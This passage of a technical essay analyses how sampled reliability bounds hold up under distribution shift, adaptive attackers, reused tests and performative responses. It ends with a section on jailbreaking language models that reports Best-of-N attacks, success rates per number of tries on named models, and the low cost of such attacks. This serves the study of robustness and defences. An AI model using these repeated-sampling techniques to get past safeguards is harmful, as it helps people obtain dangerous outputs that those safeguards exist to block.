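A tampered noise generator is an extreme case of a common problem, which is that the noise a system encounters in use rarely follows exactly the distribution the tester sampled, even when nobody interferes. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how far the new distribution is from the sampled one, and on how the tester measures that distance.

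### Two bounds for a new distribution

Suppose the tester samples perturbations from a distribution P and shows that V, the probability of failure under P, is at most ε, but the deployed system meets perturbations from another distribution, Q. If F is the set of perturbations that cause a failure, then V = P(F), and the tester now needs to know Q(F), the probability of failure under Q.

The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Since F is an event,

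Q(F) ≤ ε + TV(P, Q).

Another bound applies if Q is never more than M times as dense as P, so that no event is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. Then

Q(F) ≤ M·ε.

Either bound can be tighter. With ε = 1%, suppose Q spreads its perturbations evenly over half of the set that the tester sampled uniformly. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the first bound is 51%, but M is 2, so the second is only 2%. Suppose instead that 95% of perturbations still follow P and a hardware fault produces one fixed pattern the rest of the time. The first bound is 6%, but the second is useless because P gives that exact pattern zero probability, so M is infinite.

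Each bound holds simultaneously for every Q within the stated distance, so it still applies if an adversary studies the design before choosing a Q within that distance. The next section covers distributions that respond to the deployed system.

When an input has many numbers, a small change in the noise can make both bounds useless. Suppose the tester samples uniform noise on a CIFAR-10 image, and the real noise is uniform with a 5% smaller radius. M is then (1/0.95)^3,072, or about 3 × 10^68, and the total variation distance is almost exactly 1. The smaller noise probably causes fewer failures, but neither bound reflects this. The tester should instead draw another 688 perturbations at the smaller radius.

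### An attacker who draws only failures

Suppose an attacker samples perturbations from P and submits only those that cause a failure. If V, the probability of failure under P, is 1%, the attacker needs about 100 draws for each success. The submitted perturbations follow a distribution Q, which is P conditioned on the failure set F, so Q(F) is 1.

The total variation distance is 1 − V = 0.99, and M is 1/V = 100. The bounds are 0.01 + 0.99 = 1 and 100 × 0.01 = 1. Both are vacuous but exact, since this attacker always succeeds.

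The attacker looks much less extreme by a third measure, the *Kullback–Leibler distance*. This is the average, under Q, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's, measured in nats. For this attacker the ratio is always 1/V, so the distance is ln(1/V), or 4.6 nats for V = 0.01. The slightly quieter noise in the previous example is 157.6 nats from the tester's distribution. A tester who covered the quieter noise by allowing for every distribution within 157.6 nats would therefore also have to allow for an attacker who always succeeds.

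An attacker who uses PGD to find one perturbation and submits it every time produces a distribution even further from P. If P is continuous, the total variation distance is 1, and both M and the Kullback–Leibler distance are infinite.

### Scenario bounds for a family of distributions

An engineer who doesn't know which distribution the inputs will follow can specify a family of distributions, called the *ambiguity set*, and design for the worst one in it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys this approach, which combines the probabilities of chance-constrained programming with the worst-case reasoning of robust optimization.

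Early work mostly defined the set by averages and variances. This can be very cautious, because very different distributions can share the same average and variance. For example, under normal noise, a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away gives a failure rate of 1%. If the engineer knows only the noise's average (zero) and standard deviation, the failure rate could be as high as 15.6%. More recent work often uses all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, such as that of past data.

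*On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) applies the second kind of set to scenario optimisation. It calculates how low the violation probability must be under the sampled distribution to guarantee that it is at most ε under every distribution in the set. If the density ratio is at most M, the violation probability under the sampled distribution must be at most ε/M. The engineer can then use the usual scenario theorem with ε/M in place of ε, which multiplies the number of samples needed by roughly M.

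In their numerical example, the uncertain condition is a single number that follows one of 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance measure, they found the normal distribution to sample from that gave the smallest ambiguity set covering all 25. The table gives their results for ε = 0.01. The last column adds the number of clean draws that a tester with a fixed design would need at β = 0.001.

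| Distance measure | Size of the set | Level required under the sampled distribution | Clean draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2.05 | 0.0049 | about 1,400 |
| χ² (squared differences in density) | 0.36 | 0.0003 | about 23,000 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.19 | 0 | none sufficient |
| Hellinger (differences in the square root of density) | 0.23 | 0 | none sufficient |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0 | none sufficient |

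A total variation distance of 0.24 can add 24 percentage points to the failure rate, so a total failure rate of 1% is impossible to guarantee. For Kullback–Leibler divergence, the exact level is roughly 10^−11, which is too low for any practical test to verify. The other measures allow a higher level than the density ratio only when ε is above about 0.4, which is far too high for a safety requirement.

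The density ratio is finite only if the sampled distribution has wide enough tails. The best sampled distribution in this example had a standard deviation of 2.03, slightly larger than that of any distribution it had to cover. An engineer who expects a shift should therefore sample more extreme conditions than she expects to meet. This works well for one uncertain number, but with thousands of them M becomes enormous, as the CIFAR-10 example shows.

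Heinlein and colleagues also tested the density-ratio bound on a simulated controller, using 1,000 sampled disturbances, each a pair of numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. The real disturbances came only from the four corners of that square, where both numbers had absolute values above 0.1. The corners make up a quarter of the square, so M is 4. Because the controller chooses two numbers, the expected violation probability is at most 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, without the shift and about 0.8% with it. Over 800 repetitions, the measured violation rates were slightly below the bound, and their distribution had the predicted shape.

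In this test, each disturbance stayed the same throughout a run. If the system had drawn a new one at each of the two steps, M would have been 16, and over ten steps it would have been about a million. An attacker who always used the most harmful corner point would make M infinite even in a single step.

### Putting a ball around each sample

Total variation and the density ratio compare probabilities but do not measure how far the inputs move. Suppose a new camera makes every pixel one level brighter. The new photographs look the same as the old ones, but if none of them is identical to an old one, the total variation distance is 1 and M is infinite.

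The *Prohorov distance* takes movement into account. Two distributions P and Q are within r of each other if you can pair a draw δ from P with a draw δ′ from Q so that the two are more than r apart with probability at most r. The argument is easier to follow with separate numbers for the distance and the probability, so suppose that δ′ lies within r of δ except with probability η.

The engineer draws samples from P as before, but replaces each one with a ball of radius r. Her design must now satisfy the constraint at every point of every ball:

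f(θ, z) ≤ 0 for every z within r of δ_i, for i = 1, …, N.

If f is convex in θ, its maximum over a ball is too, so the scenario theorem still applies. With confidence 1 − β, the ball around a fresh draw from P contains a failure with probability at most ε. A draw from Q can fail only if it is more than r from its partner, which has probability at most η, or if its partner's ball contains a failure, which has probability at most ε. Its failure probability is therefore at most ε + η.

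In the one-variable example from the section on worst-case failures, subtracting 0.01 from the smallest sample gives the same solution as placing a ball of radius 0.01 around every sample.

This method includes worst-case perturbations in the sampled problem by making each of the N constraints cover every point in a ball of radius r. This adds little work if f is linear in the condition. For a Euclidean ball, the maximum of f is then its value at the centre plus r times the length of the coefficient vector. For a neural network, finding the maximum is the problem that a formal verifier has to solve for each image. Adversarial training, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as closely related to distributionally robust optimisation, uses PGD to approximate the same maximum around each training image.

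Heinlein and colleagues point out that the Prohorov distance is hard to calculate even for common distributions. But a tester doesn't need to calculate it if the attacker can change each image by at most r, because she can use that r with η = 0. She can sample 688 images and have a verifier check the ball around each one, as in the section on certifying every perturbation. If the attacker can also replace 2% of the images with arbitrary ones, the bound rises from 1% to 3%.

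The guarantee depends on what the evaluator samples. If she draws 688 random perturbations of a single image and puts a small ball around each, the balls are very unlikely to reach the corner of the perturbation set where an attack on a high-dimensional classifier succeeds. They would be sure to reach every corner only if each ball were about as large as the perturbation set itself.

### Learning the most harmful noise

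A tester who doesn't know the noise distribution or how far it may shift can search for a distribution that causes many failures. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* does this by training a noise generator against a fixed classifier.

The generator is a Gaussian mixture, which picks one of several normal distributions at random and draws a coarse pattern from it. The method enlarges this pattern to the size of the image and keeps it within the permitted radius. Small neural networks set the mixture's probabilities, centres and spreads, and can make them depend on the image, its label or both. Training adjusts these networks to reduce the classifier's margin on training images. The tester applies random noise from the trained generator to test images and counts how many labels stay the same.

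The next table gives the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, as percentages of the images the network classified correctly without noise. The mixtures had seven components.

| Perturbation | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned noise, depending on image and label | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| Learned noise, depending on label only | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
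| PGD, 10 steps | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

At the largest radius, the learned noise caused more than eight times as many errors as uniform noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the same kind of network kept 95.17% of its labels under uniform noise but only 53.20% under learned noise. A tester who assumed uniform noise could greatly underestimate the failure rate under smoother noise.

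The paper defines its measure as the lowest accuracy over a family of distributions. This minimum would equal worst-case accuracy if the family included every distribution, even those that always produce one chosen perturbation for each image. But the family includes only distributions of enlarged patterns drawn from mixtures of at most 12 components. On the same ResNet18 at 16/255, AutoAttack left no images correctly classified.

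The reported figures aren't guaranteed minimums even within this family. Noise that can depend on both the image and the label should do at least as much harm as noise that depends on the label alone, since the generator could ignore the image. In the table, however, it does less harm at every radius, so training must have failed to find the worst distribution. The paper nevertheless concludes that stronger dependence consistently gives lower estimates. In another test, on a ResNet50, switching the source of the generator's image description to a ResNet18 lowered accuracy from 86.81% to 80.12%.

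Each figure is therefore an upper limit on the lowest accuracy in the family. The method is still useful for its stated purpose of assessing natural noise and unsophisticated random attacks. A tester who fixes the generator and then draws fresh noise from it can also use the 688-draw rule to certify a failure rate, but only for that generator.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It uses calibration examples with known answers to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, called the *coverage*. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in autonomous systems.

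The tester chooses a score that is high when an answer fits the input badly. For a classifier, she can use one minus the probability the network gives to a label. Suppose she has N = 999 calibration images and permits a miss rate of ε = 10%. She computes the score of the correct label for each image and takes the 900th smallest score as her threshold, because (N + 1)(1 − ε) = 900. For a new image, the system returns every label with a score at or below this threshold.

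The guarantee relies on *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the new image and the 999 calibration images are exchangeable, the new correct label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). The score is therefore among the lowest 900 with probability 90%, and when it is, the set contains the correct label. This holds however inaccurate the network is, although a poor network will produce larger sets.

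This is closely related to scenario optimisation, because the threshold solves a one-variable scenario program in which the tester discards the 99 highest scores. If she discarded none, the leave-one-out argument would give an expected miss rate of at most 1/(N + 1). *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck et al., 2025) cites several recent papers that recover conformal guarantees from scenario theory.

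The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so it has no confidence parameter β. For a single set of 999 images, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that coverage is at least about 87%.

### When only the test input changes

An attacker who perturbs the new image but not the calibration images breaks exchangeability. The threshold is still based on clean images, while the attacker raises the correct label's score until the label drops out of the prediction set.

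Suppose a model estimates a distance, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one metre. With plenty of calibration data, an interval with 90% coverage extends 1.645 metres on each side of the estimate. If an attacker who knows the true distance can push the estimate further from it by up to a fixed amount, the tester can restore 90% coverage by adding that amount to each side of the interval.

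| Largest push | Coverage under attack, original interval | Width of repaired interval | Coverage without attack, repaired interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 90% | 3.29 m | 90% |
| 0.5 m | 75% | 4.29 m | 96.8% |
| 1 m | 48% | 5.29 m | 99.2% |
| 2 m | 0% | 7.29 m | 99.97% |

The repair makes the interval wider even when nobody attacks. If the model is a neural network, the tester must also find out how far an attacker can push its output, which is the hard part.

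The defender could instead run PGD on the calibration images and compute the threshold from the attacked versions. If the attacker runs exactly the same procedure on the new image, it is again exchangeable with the calibration images. But if the attacker uses a stronger attack, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Repairs by smoothing and by verification

Gendler and colleagues proposed repairing the guarantee with randomised smoothing in 2022, and Jeary and colleagues proposed using formal verification in 2024. Both methods cover every perturbation up to a stated radius r, whichever attack produced it.

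With smoothing, the system averages each label's score over many noisy copies of the image. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and their average is S, then by the Neyman–Pearson argument in the section on smoothing, a perturbation of Euclidean length r can raise the average to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) + r/σ). The tester calibrates a threshold τ on clean images and then raises it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + r/σ). If the correct label would have been in the clean image's set under τ, it is also in the perturbed image's set under the raised threshold.

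Suppose τ is 0.8. Without an attacker, the set then includes every label with an average probability of at least 20%. At most five labels can meet that threshold, because the probabilities add up to one. This limit on the number of labels rises quickly with r.

| r/σ | Average probability a label needs | Most labels the set can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 11 |
| 1 | 3.3% | 30 |
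| 2 | 0.22% | 445 |

Typical sets are smaller than these limits, but a set with dozens of labels is of little use. Covering a change of 8/255 in every number of a CIFAR-10 image requires a radius of 1.74. At that radius, with σ = 0.5 and the same τ, a label would need an average probability of only about eight in a million to be included, so most sets would probably contain nearly all ten labels. The system also has to estimate the averages from a limited number of noisy copies, and the guarantee is valid only if the thresholds allow for the estimation error.

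A verifier can work directly with the original network's scores. The clean version of a possibly perturbed image must lie within r of the image received. For each label, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the score over all images within that distance, and the system includes the label if the bound is at or below the clean threshold. If the clean image's set would have contained the correct label, this set does too.

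The tester can also do this work in advance by computing an upper bound on the correct label's score over the ball around each calibration image and setting the threshold from those bounds. This again uses the method of putting a ball around each sample. The system then doesn't need to run a verifier during use, so it can respond as quickly as before. In both versions, loose bounds make the sets larger but don't invalidate the guarantee, and the network has to be small enough for the verifier to handle.

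Under both repairs, the 90% is still an average over randomly drawn images. An attacker who can also choose the image can look for one whose set already omits the correct label, and then he doesn't need to perturb it.

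## Do the bounds survive an attacker who reacts to the samples or to the deployed system?

The sampled bounds assume that the tester draws samples from a fixed distribution, the design is then finalized, and a new input then arrives from the same distribution. Feedback can violate these assumptions in three ways. An attacker may supply some of the data during sampling, a designer may repair the system and rerun the same tests, or attackers may change their inputs in response to the deployed system. A larger sample can restore the guarantee when an attacker supplies some of the data, and fresh or carefully guarded tests can restore it after repairs. When attackers respond to the deployed system, the existing theory works only if their response is weak.

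### An attacker who supplies the data

A company that can't store all its traffic might keep a random tenth of it for testing. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) models this as a game of T rounds in which an attacker tries to make the sample misrepresent the stream. In each round, the attacker submits an element, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the attacker sees the result before choosing the next element. *Bernoulli sampling* keeps each element with a fixed probability p. *Reservoir sampling* stores the first k elements, then keeps the i-th with probability k/i, each time replacing a random stored element so that the sample stays at k.

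Suppose the elements are numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker first submits 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, he moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. He always submits the midpoint of the remaining range, so every new number is larger than all the kept numbers and smaller than all the rejected ones. Under Bernoulli sampling, the final sample is exactly the smallest numbers in the stream.

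Suppose the stream has 6,880 numbers, the sampler keeps 688 of them, and the tester sets an alarm at the highest number in her sample. If the stream were fixed in advance, she could state with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of it lies above the alarm level. Under this attack, the other 6,192 numbers, 90% of the stream, all lie above it. Reservoir sampling does little better, because its final sample still comes from the lowest part of the stream.

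Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, retell the attack and point out that recommendation systems and interactive databases create a similar feedback loop even without an attacker, because users choose their next action after seeing the last output.

The attack needs very precise numbers because each halving uses up one binary digit. With 64-bit whole numbers, the attacker runs out of digits after 64 rounds. He can last longer by cutting the range unequally. If the sampler keeps 1% of elements, he submits a number 99% of the way up the range, so that a rejection, the usual outcome, removes only 1% of the range. The 64 bits then last for about 790 rounds on average, but the sampler keeps only about eight elements in that time, so the attacker still runs out of precision if the sample is large enough.

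### How much larger the sample must be

Adaptive choice hardly helps the attacker against a single event that the tester fixed in advance, such as "the number is above 0.7". Whenever he submits a number above 0.7, the sampler keeps it with probability p, whatever has happened before. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev track the difference between two quantities: the kept numbers above 0.7 divided by pT, and all submitted numbers above 0.7 divided by T. Each such submission raises the difference by 1/(pT) − 1/T with probability p and lowers it by 1/T otherwise, so the average change is zero. The attacker can decide when to bet, but every bet is fair. A standard inequality for fair games then limits how far the difference can drift. For reservoir sampling, the event's share of the sample is within α of its share of the stream, with confidence 1 − β, if

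k ≥ 2 ln(2/β) / α².

The attacker's advantage comes from claims that the tester chooses after seeing the sample, such as her alarm level. If she might choose any of M events, she can divide β by M and require the bound to hold for all of them at once:

k ≥ 2 (ln M + ln(2/β)) / α².

With α = 5% and β = 0.001, covering one event fixed in advance takes 6,081 samples, while covering every possible 64-bit alarm level takes 41,570, about seven times as many.

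A finished classifier's failures form one event, fixed before the sampling starts, so an attacker who feeds the stream and watches the sampler can do little to hide how often they occur. But the attacker can submit only harmless inputs until the sampling ends and harmful ones afterwards, because the guarantee covers only the stream that the tester sampled.

The result concerns data collection and does not stop an attacker from using PGD to perturb a single test input.

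### From VC dimension to Littlestone dimension

For a stream fixed in advance, the necessary sample size depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of points from which a family of sets can pick out every subset. The sets "all numbers up to b" have VC dimension 1 at any precision, because they can include or exclude any single point but can't include the larger of two points without the smaller. The attacker's advantage still grows with precision. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that, for these sets and a suitable range of precisions, a reservoir smaller than a constant times ln M / ln T is not safe. The VC dimension therefore cannot determine the sample size in the adaptive game.

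*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) shows that the *Littlestone dimension* takes its place. This is the largest number of yes-or-no questions about whether a set contains a given element that someone can plan, each depending on the earlier answers, such that every sequence of answers fits some set in the family. For example, suppose the family consists of the sets "all numbers up to b", where b is a whole number from 0 to 7. The first question is whether the set contains 4. The second is about 6 after a yes and about 2 after a no, and the third separates the two remaining values of b. Each of the eight possible sequences of answers fits exactly one value of b, so the Littlestone dimension is 3.

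*Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (Dogariu and Yu, 2023) notes that the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, because the questions for the VC dimension cannot depend on earlier answers. Doubling the number of possible values of b adds one question. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 64 for 2^64 values, and it is infinite if b can be any real number. The midpoint attack follows this tree of questions, with the sampler's random decisions as the answers.

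Alon and colleagues prove that a sample whose size doesn't depend on the stream's length can withstand every attacker exactly when the Littlestone dimension D is finite. The number of samples needed is then at most a constant times (D + ln(1/β))/α², for both Bernoulli and reservoir sampling. This can be far smaller than the bound based on ln M. For example, to find which 64-bit values make up a large share of the stream, the tester uses one set per value. That gives 2^64 sets, so ln M is about 44, but D is only 1, because once one value is known to be in a set, every other value is known to be outside it.

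They prove a similar result for ε-nets, the samples that Blohm and colleagues used to choose a safe distance and a confidence level after seeing the data. The corner-shaped regions in that method have a VC dimension of 2, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite if distances can be any real number, because the regions include thresholds on distance alone. So the calculated sample size would not be enough if an attacker could supply the images one by one and see which ones the tester kept.

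### Repairs and reused tests

A designer can create a feedback loop without any attacker. Suppose a classifier fails on seven of the tester's 688 perturbations, and the designer adds a rule that recognises those seven inputs and returns the right label. The classifier now passes all 688 tests, but its violation probability V is essentially unchanged.

The 688-draw rule no longer applies once the draws have influenced the classifier, even through less blatant repairs. For example, if the designer tries 1,000 unrelated variants that each fail on just over 1% of perturbations, the chance that at least one passes all 688 tests is about 63%.

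The simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples after every repair. To allow up to ten rounds at ε = 1% with a total β of 0.001, the tester gives each round a β of 0.0001, which requires 917 samples per round. If all ten rounds are needed, the total is 9,170 samples, but the designer can study every failure.

She can also keep the same samples and use a union bound. Before drawing them, she imagines a list of every classifier the designer might submit after any possible history of test results. If the list has M entries, the probability that at least one entry with V above ε passes all N tests is at most M(1 − ε)^N. M depends on how much the designer learns from each test.

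| What the designer learns each round | Classifiers on the list, ten rounds | Draws needed, ε = 1%, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, but with fresh samples each round | not needed | 917 a round, up to 9,170 |
| Only pass or fail, same samples | 10 | 917 |
| The number of failures, same samples | about N^9 | about 8,800 |
| Which samples failed, same samples | up to 2^N or more | no number is enough by this argument |

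If the designer learns only whether each attempt passed or failed, the list is short. The process stops at the first pass, so the tenth attempt can only follow nine failures. If the designer also sees which samples failed, the list grows faster than extra samples can rule out its entries, unless something else limits the possible repairs.

Woodruff and Zhou describe a similar remedy for streaming algorithms, which works when the output changes significantly only a few times, because there are then few possible histories. They also describe using *differential privacy*, which adds noise so that the answers barely depend on any one data point or random choice. For some streaming problems, this improves memory use quadratically over the earlier methods.

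In 2015, Dwork and colleagues applied differential privacy to repeated testing in a method they called the *reusable holdout*. The designer may study a training set freely but can query the test set, or holdout, only through a program. When the designer asks for a failure rate, the program compares the rates on the two sets. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout rate with added noise. Otherwise it returns the training rate, which reveals very little about the holdout. The program can therefore answer many queries from the same holdout, as long as few of them expose a real difference between the two sets.

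The reusable holdout gives a designer more information than pass or fail without requiring new samples every round. But its answers contain noise, and the number of samples it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so it suits a failure rate near 10% better than one that must stay below 1%. For small ε, the tester will usually do better with fresh samples or a strict pass-or-fail rule.

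### Inputs that respond to the design

Once a system is in use, its behaviour may change the inputs it receives. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) extends scenario optimisation to this case. P_θ denotes the distribution of inputs after an operator deploys the design θ. A *performative solution* is the best design among all those with a violation probability of at most ε under the distribution that the solution itself produces. It is a fixed point, meaning that the operator would choose it again after deploying it and collecting new data.

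To find one, the operator deploys a design, draws samples from the resulting inputs, solves the scenario program, deploys the solution and repeats. In each round, the usual scenario theorem bounds the new design's violation probability only under the inputs that the old design produced.

A simple filter shows the difference. Suppose the filter gives each prompt a suspicion score and blocks any prompt that scores θ or more. The operator wants θ as high as possible, to block fewer harmless prompts, but will let through at most 1% of malicious ones. Malicious scores are spread evenly over a ten-point range, and attackers lower them all by rewording their prompts. When θ is 10, 1% of malicious scores are below 8. For each point the operator lowers θ, the attackers lower their scores by another K points. The table ignores sampling error.

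| Round | θ if K = 0.5 | Malicious prompts let through | θ if K = 1 | Malicious prompts let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21% | 10 | 21% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% | 8 | 21% |
| 3 | 7 | 6% | 6 | 21% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 3.5% | 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 6.25 | 2.25% | 2 | 21% |

From round 2 on, each θ would have let through only 1% of the *previous* round's malicious prompts, so the scenario bound holds every time. With K = 0.5, the process approaches a fixed point at θ = 6, where 1% of malicious prompts get through. With K = 1, the operator keeps tightening the filter without any benefit.

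Zhu and Han assume that when the deployed design moves by one unit, the violation probability of any given design changes by at most L_P. The new design's violation probability under its own inputs is then at most ε plus L_P times the size of the latest change. For K = 0.5, L_P is 5% per point, so moving θ from 10 to 8 gives a bound of 1% + 10% = 11%, which matches the table.

The convergence proof assumes that K, the most the best design can change per unit of change in the deployed design, is below 1. The paper describes this as the case where the decision only weakly affects the inputs. An attacker who runs PGD against each new version may respond much more abruptly, because a small change in the design can lead him to choose an entirely different perturbation.

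Their general model of attackers specifies how strongly an attacker responds. In its main example, he chooses a distribution of inputs to maximise his average reward minus τ times the distribution's Kullback–Leibler distance from ordinary behaviour. Suppose he earns 1 for each success and 0 otherwise, and can choose any distribution. Inputs that succeed 1% of the time under ordinary behaviour then succeed 2.7% of the time if τ is 1, 60% if τ is 0.2 and 99.6% if τ is 0.1. Whether a bound survives this response therefore depends on the size of the penalty for changing behaviour, which can't be estimated from samples collected before attackers respond.

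### Does a stable design exist?

Zhu and Han also claim that a performative solution exists without the condition on K. They rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of best designs to be convex for every deployed design. They prove that this set is non-empty and compact, but they don't prove that it is convex, and it need not be convex.

Suppose an operator wants a setting between −2 and 2 that is as close to zero as possible. One kind of attack succeeds unless the setting is −1 or lower, and another succeeds unless it is 1 or higher. Each makes up 1% of inputs, and the remaining inputs never cause a failure. If the allowed failure rate ε is 1%, the operator can tolerate one kind of attack but not both, so the best settings are −1 and 1. Any setting between them allows both kinds, so the set of best settings isn't convex.

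Now suppose attackers move towards whichever kind currently works. If she chooses 1, the kind that gets through rises to 1.5% of inputs and the other falls to 0.5%, so her best setting becomes −1. The attackers then switch, and her best setting returns to 1. No setting is a fixed point. Blurring the two cut-offs slightly makes the example satisfy every condition of the existence theorem, and there is still no fixed point. The theorem is therefore false as stated, so the missing step in its proof cannot be filled in without changing the theorem.

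The convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming a single best design and K below 1. But the proof that a finite K exists also has a gap. It bounds the *square* of the distance between two best designs by a multiple of the change in the deployed design, so it does not rule out a tiny change moving the best design much further. An operator would have to establish K for her own system.

The version with samples needs another doubtful assumption, that the scenario solution approaches the chance-constrained solution as the number of samples grows. In the earlier example, which seeks the largest θ below every δ between 0 and 1, the chance-constrained solution at ε = 1% is 0.01, but the scenario solution is the smallest sample, which approaches zero. Scenario solutions typically tend towards the robust solution because they must satisfy every sample. Discarding about 1% of the samples would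 bring the scenario solution closer to the chance-constrained one, but Zhu and Han's procedure keeps all of them.

### The jailbreak filter

Zhu and Han apply their method to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a language model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Their filter works on a prompt's embedding ξ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It calculates the score w·ξ, where w is a list of weights, and classifies the prompt as harmless if the score is positive and malicious if it is negative. Let y be +1 for a harmless prompt and −1 for a malicious one. The filter is right when the margin y(w·ξ) is positive, and the operator requires a margin of at least 1 for all but a share ε of prompts.

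An attacker starts from an embedding ξ₀ and rewrites the prompt. In the paper, he chooses the new embedding ξ to maximise

y(w·ξ) − cost of moving from ξ₀ to ξ.

The first term is the filter's margin for classifying the prompt correctly. An attacker who maximises it for a malicious prompt pushes the score further below zero, which helps the filter catch the prompt. Zhu and Han keep the same sign in their solution, so the margin rises by α|w|², where α is positive and depends on |w|, the length of the weight vector. The filter's constraint therefore becomes easier to meet when attackers respond.

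With |w| = 2 and the constants in the example formula for α set to 1, rewriting a prompt changes its score by 4/3. A malicious prompt with a score of −1 just meets the required margin. Under the published formula, rewriting lowers its score to −2.33, and the filter blocks it by a wider margin. If the attacker minimises the margin, the score rises to 0.33 and the prompt gets through. The sign is probably a mistake, since the surrounding text describes attackers who evade the filter, but the equations as published model attackers who make their prompts easier to block.

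Correcting the sign would also make the problem simpler. In the example formula, α is 1/(λ + κ|w|) for positive constants λ and κ, so the attacker moves a prompt straight towards the boundary by less than 1/κ. For a linear filter, this is the most harmful perturbation of its length. An operator who knew κ could therefore account for the attacker's response by requiring each malicious prompt in her sample to lie an extra 1/κ from the boundary. She would not need to collect new samples after each deployment.

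The numerical results don't show whether the filter stops attacks. Zhu and Han plot the filter and the rewritten prompts over several rounds, the convergence of the filter's weights, and the growing number of samples. They don't report what share of malicious prompts got through or what share of harmless prompts the filter blocked, and they don't compare it with a fixed filter. A simulation can converge while many attacks still succeed, and convergence is even less informative if the simulated attackers follow the published formula and make their own prompts easier to detect.

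## What do sampled guarantees say about attacks on language models?

Zhu and Han's filter represents a prompt as a list of numbers, so rewording a prompt moves it by a measurable distance, as a perturbation does with an image. Real prompts have no agreed measure of distance. Counting the words that differ doesn't reliably show how much a request has changed, because deleting "not" can reverse it and a paraphrase can change every word but ask for the same thing. Testers therefore have no natural perturbation set in which to look for jailbreaks.

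Language models also differ from image classifiers in that their outputs are usually random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and draws one, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. A sampled guarantee may concern the choice of prompt, the model's randomness, or random changes that a defence makes to the prompt. An attacker controls the choice of prompt and can resubmit it to redraw the model's output and the defence's changes as often as the operator allows.

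### Repeated attempts

If each try at a harmful request succeeds independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 99.9% after 688.

The 688-draw rule uses the same arithmetic. After 688 clean draws, V may still be close to 1%. If it is, an attacker who makes 688 tries will almost certainly succeed. To keep the total risk over 100 tries to 1%, the tester needs V to be at most about 0.01%, which takes about 68,700 clean draws. If attackers can open new accounts, she has to count their tries across all their accounts.

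Repeated attempts help the attacker less when the 1% success rate is an average over requests with different success rates. If half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, 100 tries per request will succeed on 43% of all requests, and more tries can never raise that above half.

Repetition also makes a grading error more likely. A judge that labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful will report at least one false success in 63% of runs of 100 harmless answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. Even at 42%, a single refusal is poor evidence that a prompt is safe.

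### How success grows with the number of tries

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how repeated attempts affect the leading models of the time. The attack sends randomly altered but still readable versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer. The researchers used 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 tries for each, and manually reviewed the answers that an automatic grader had flagged.

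Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. With 100 altered versions of each request, the figure was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose from 0% with one unaltered try to 50% with 10,000 altered ones. A run with 100 tries on GPT-4o cost $9 and got harmful answers to half of the requests.

This attacker draws from a fixed distribution and uses the answers only to decide when to stop, so he is not adaptive. Random noise rarely finds the image classifier failures that PGD finds, but random sampling alone was an effective attack on these language models. Part of the effect came from the models' own randomness, since repeating an unaltered request sometimes worked too. But with 500 tries on text, altering the request raised the success rate by a factor of 3.5 to 22 on three leading models.

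The requests clearly differed in difficulty. If each had the same chance per try, 41% after 100 tries would imply 99.5% after 1,000, yet Sonnet had reached only 78% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the slower growth with a power law:

−ln(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Each tenfold increase in N divides the left side of this formula by the same factor. A curve through Sonnet's two figures would give a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. When fitted to the first 1,000 tries on text, the formula predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. It consistently underestimated the rate for the models that were easiest to break.

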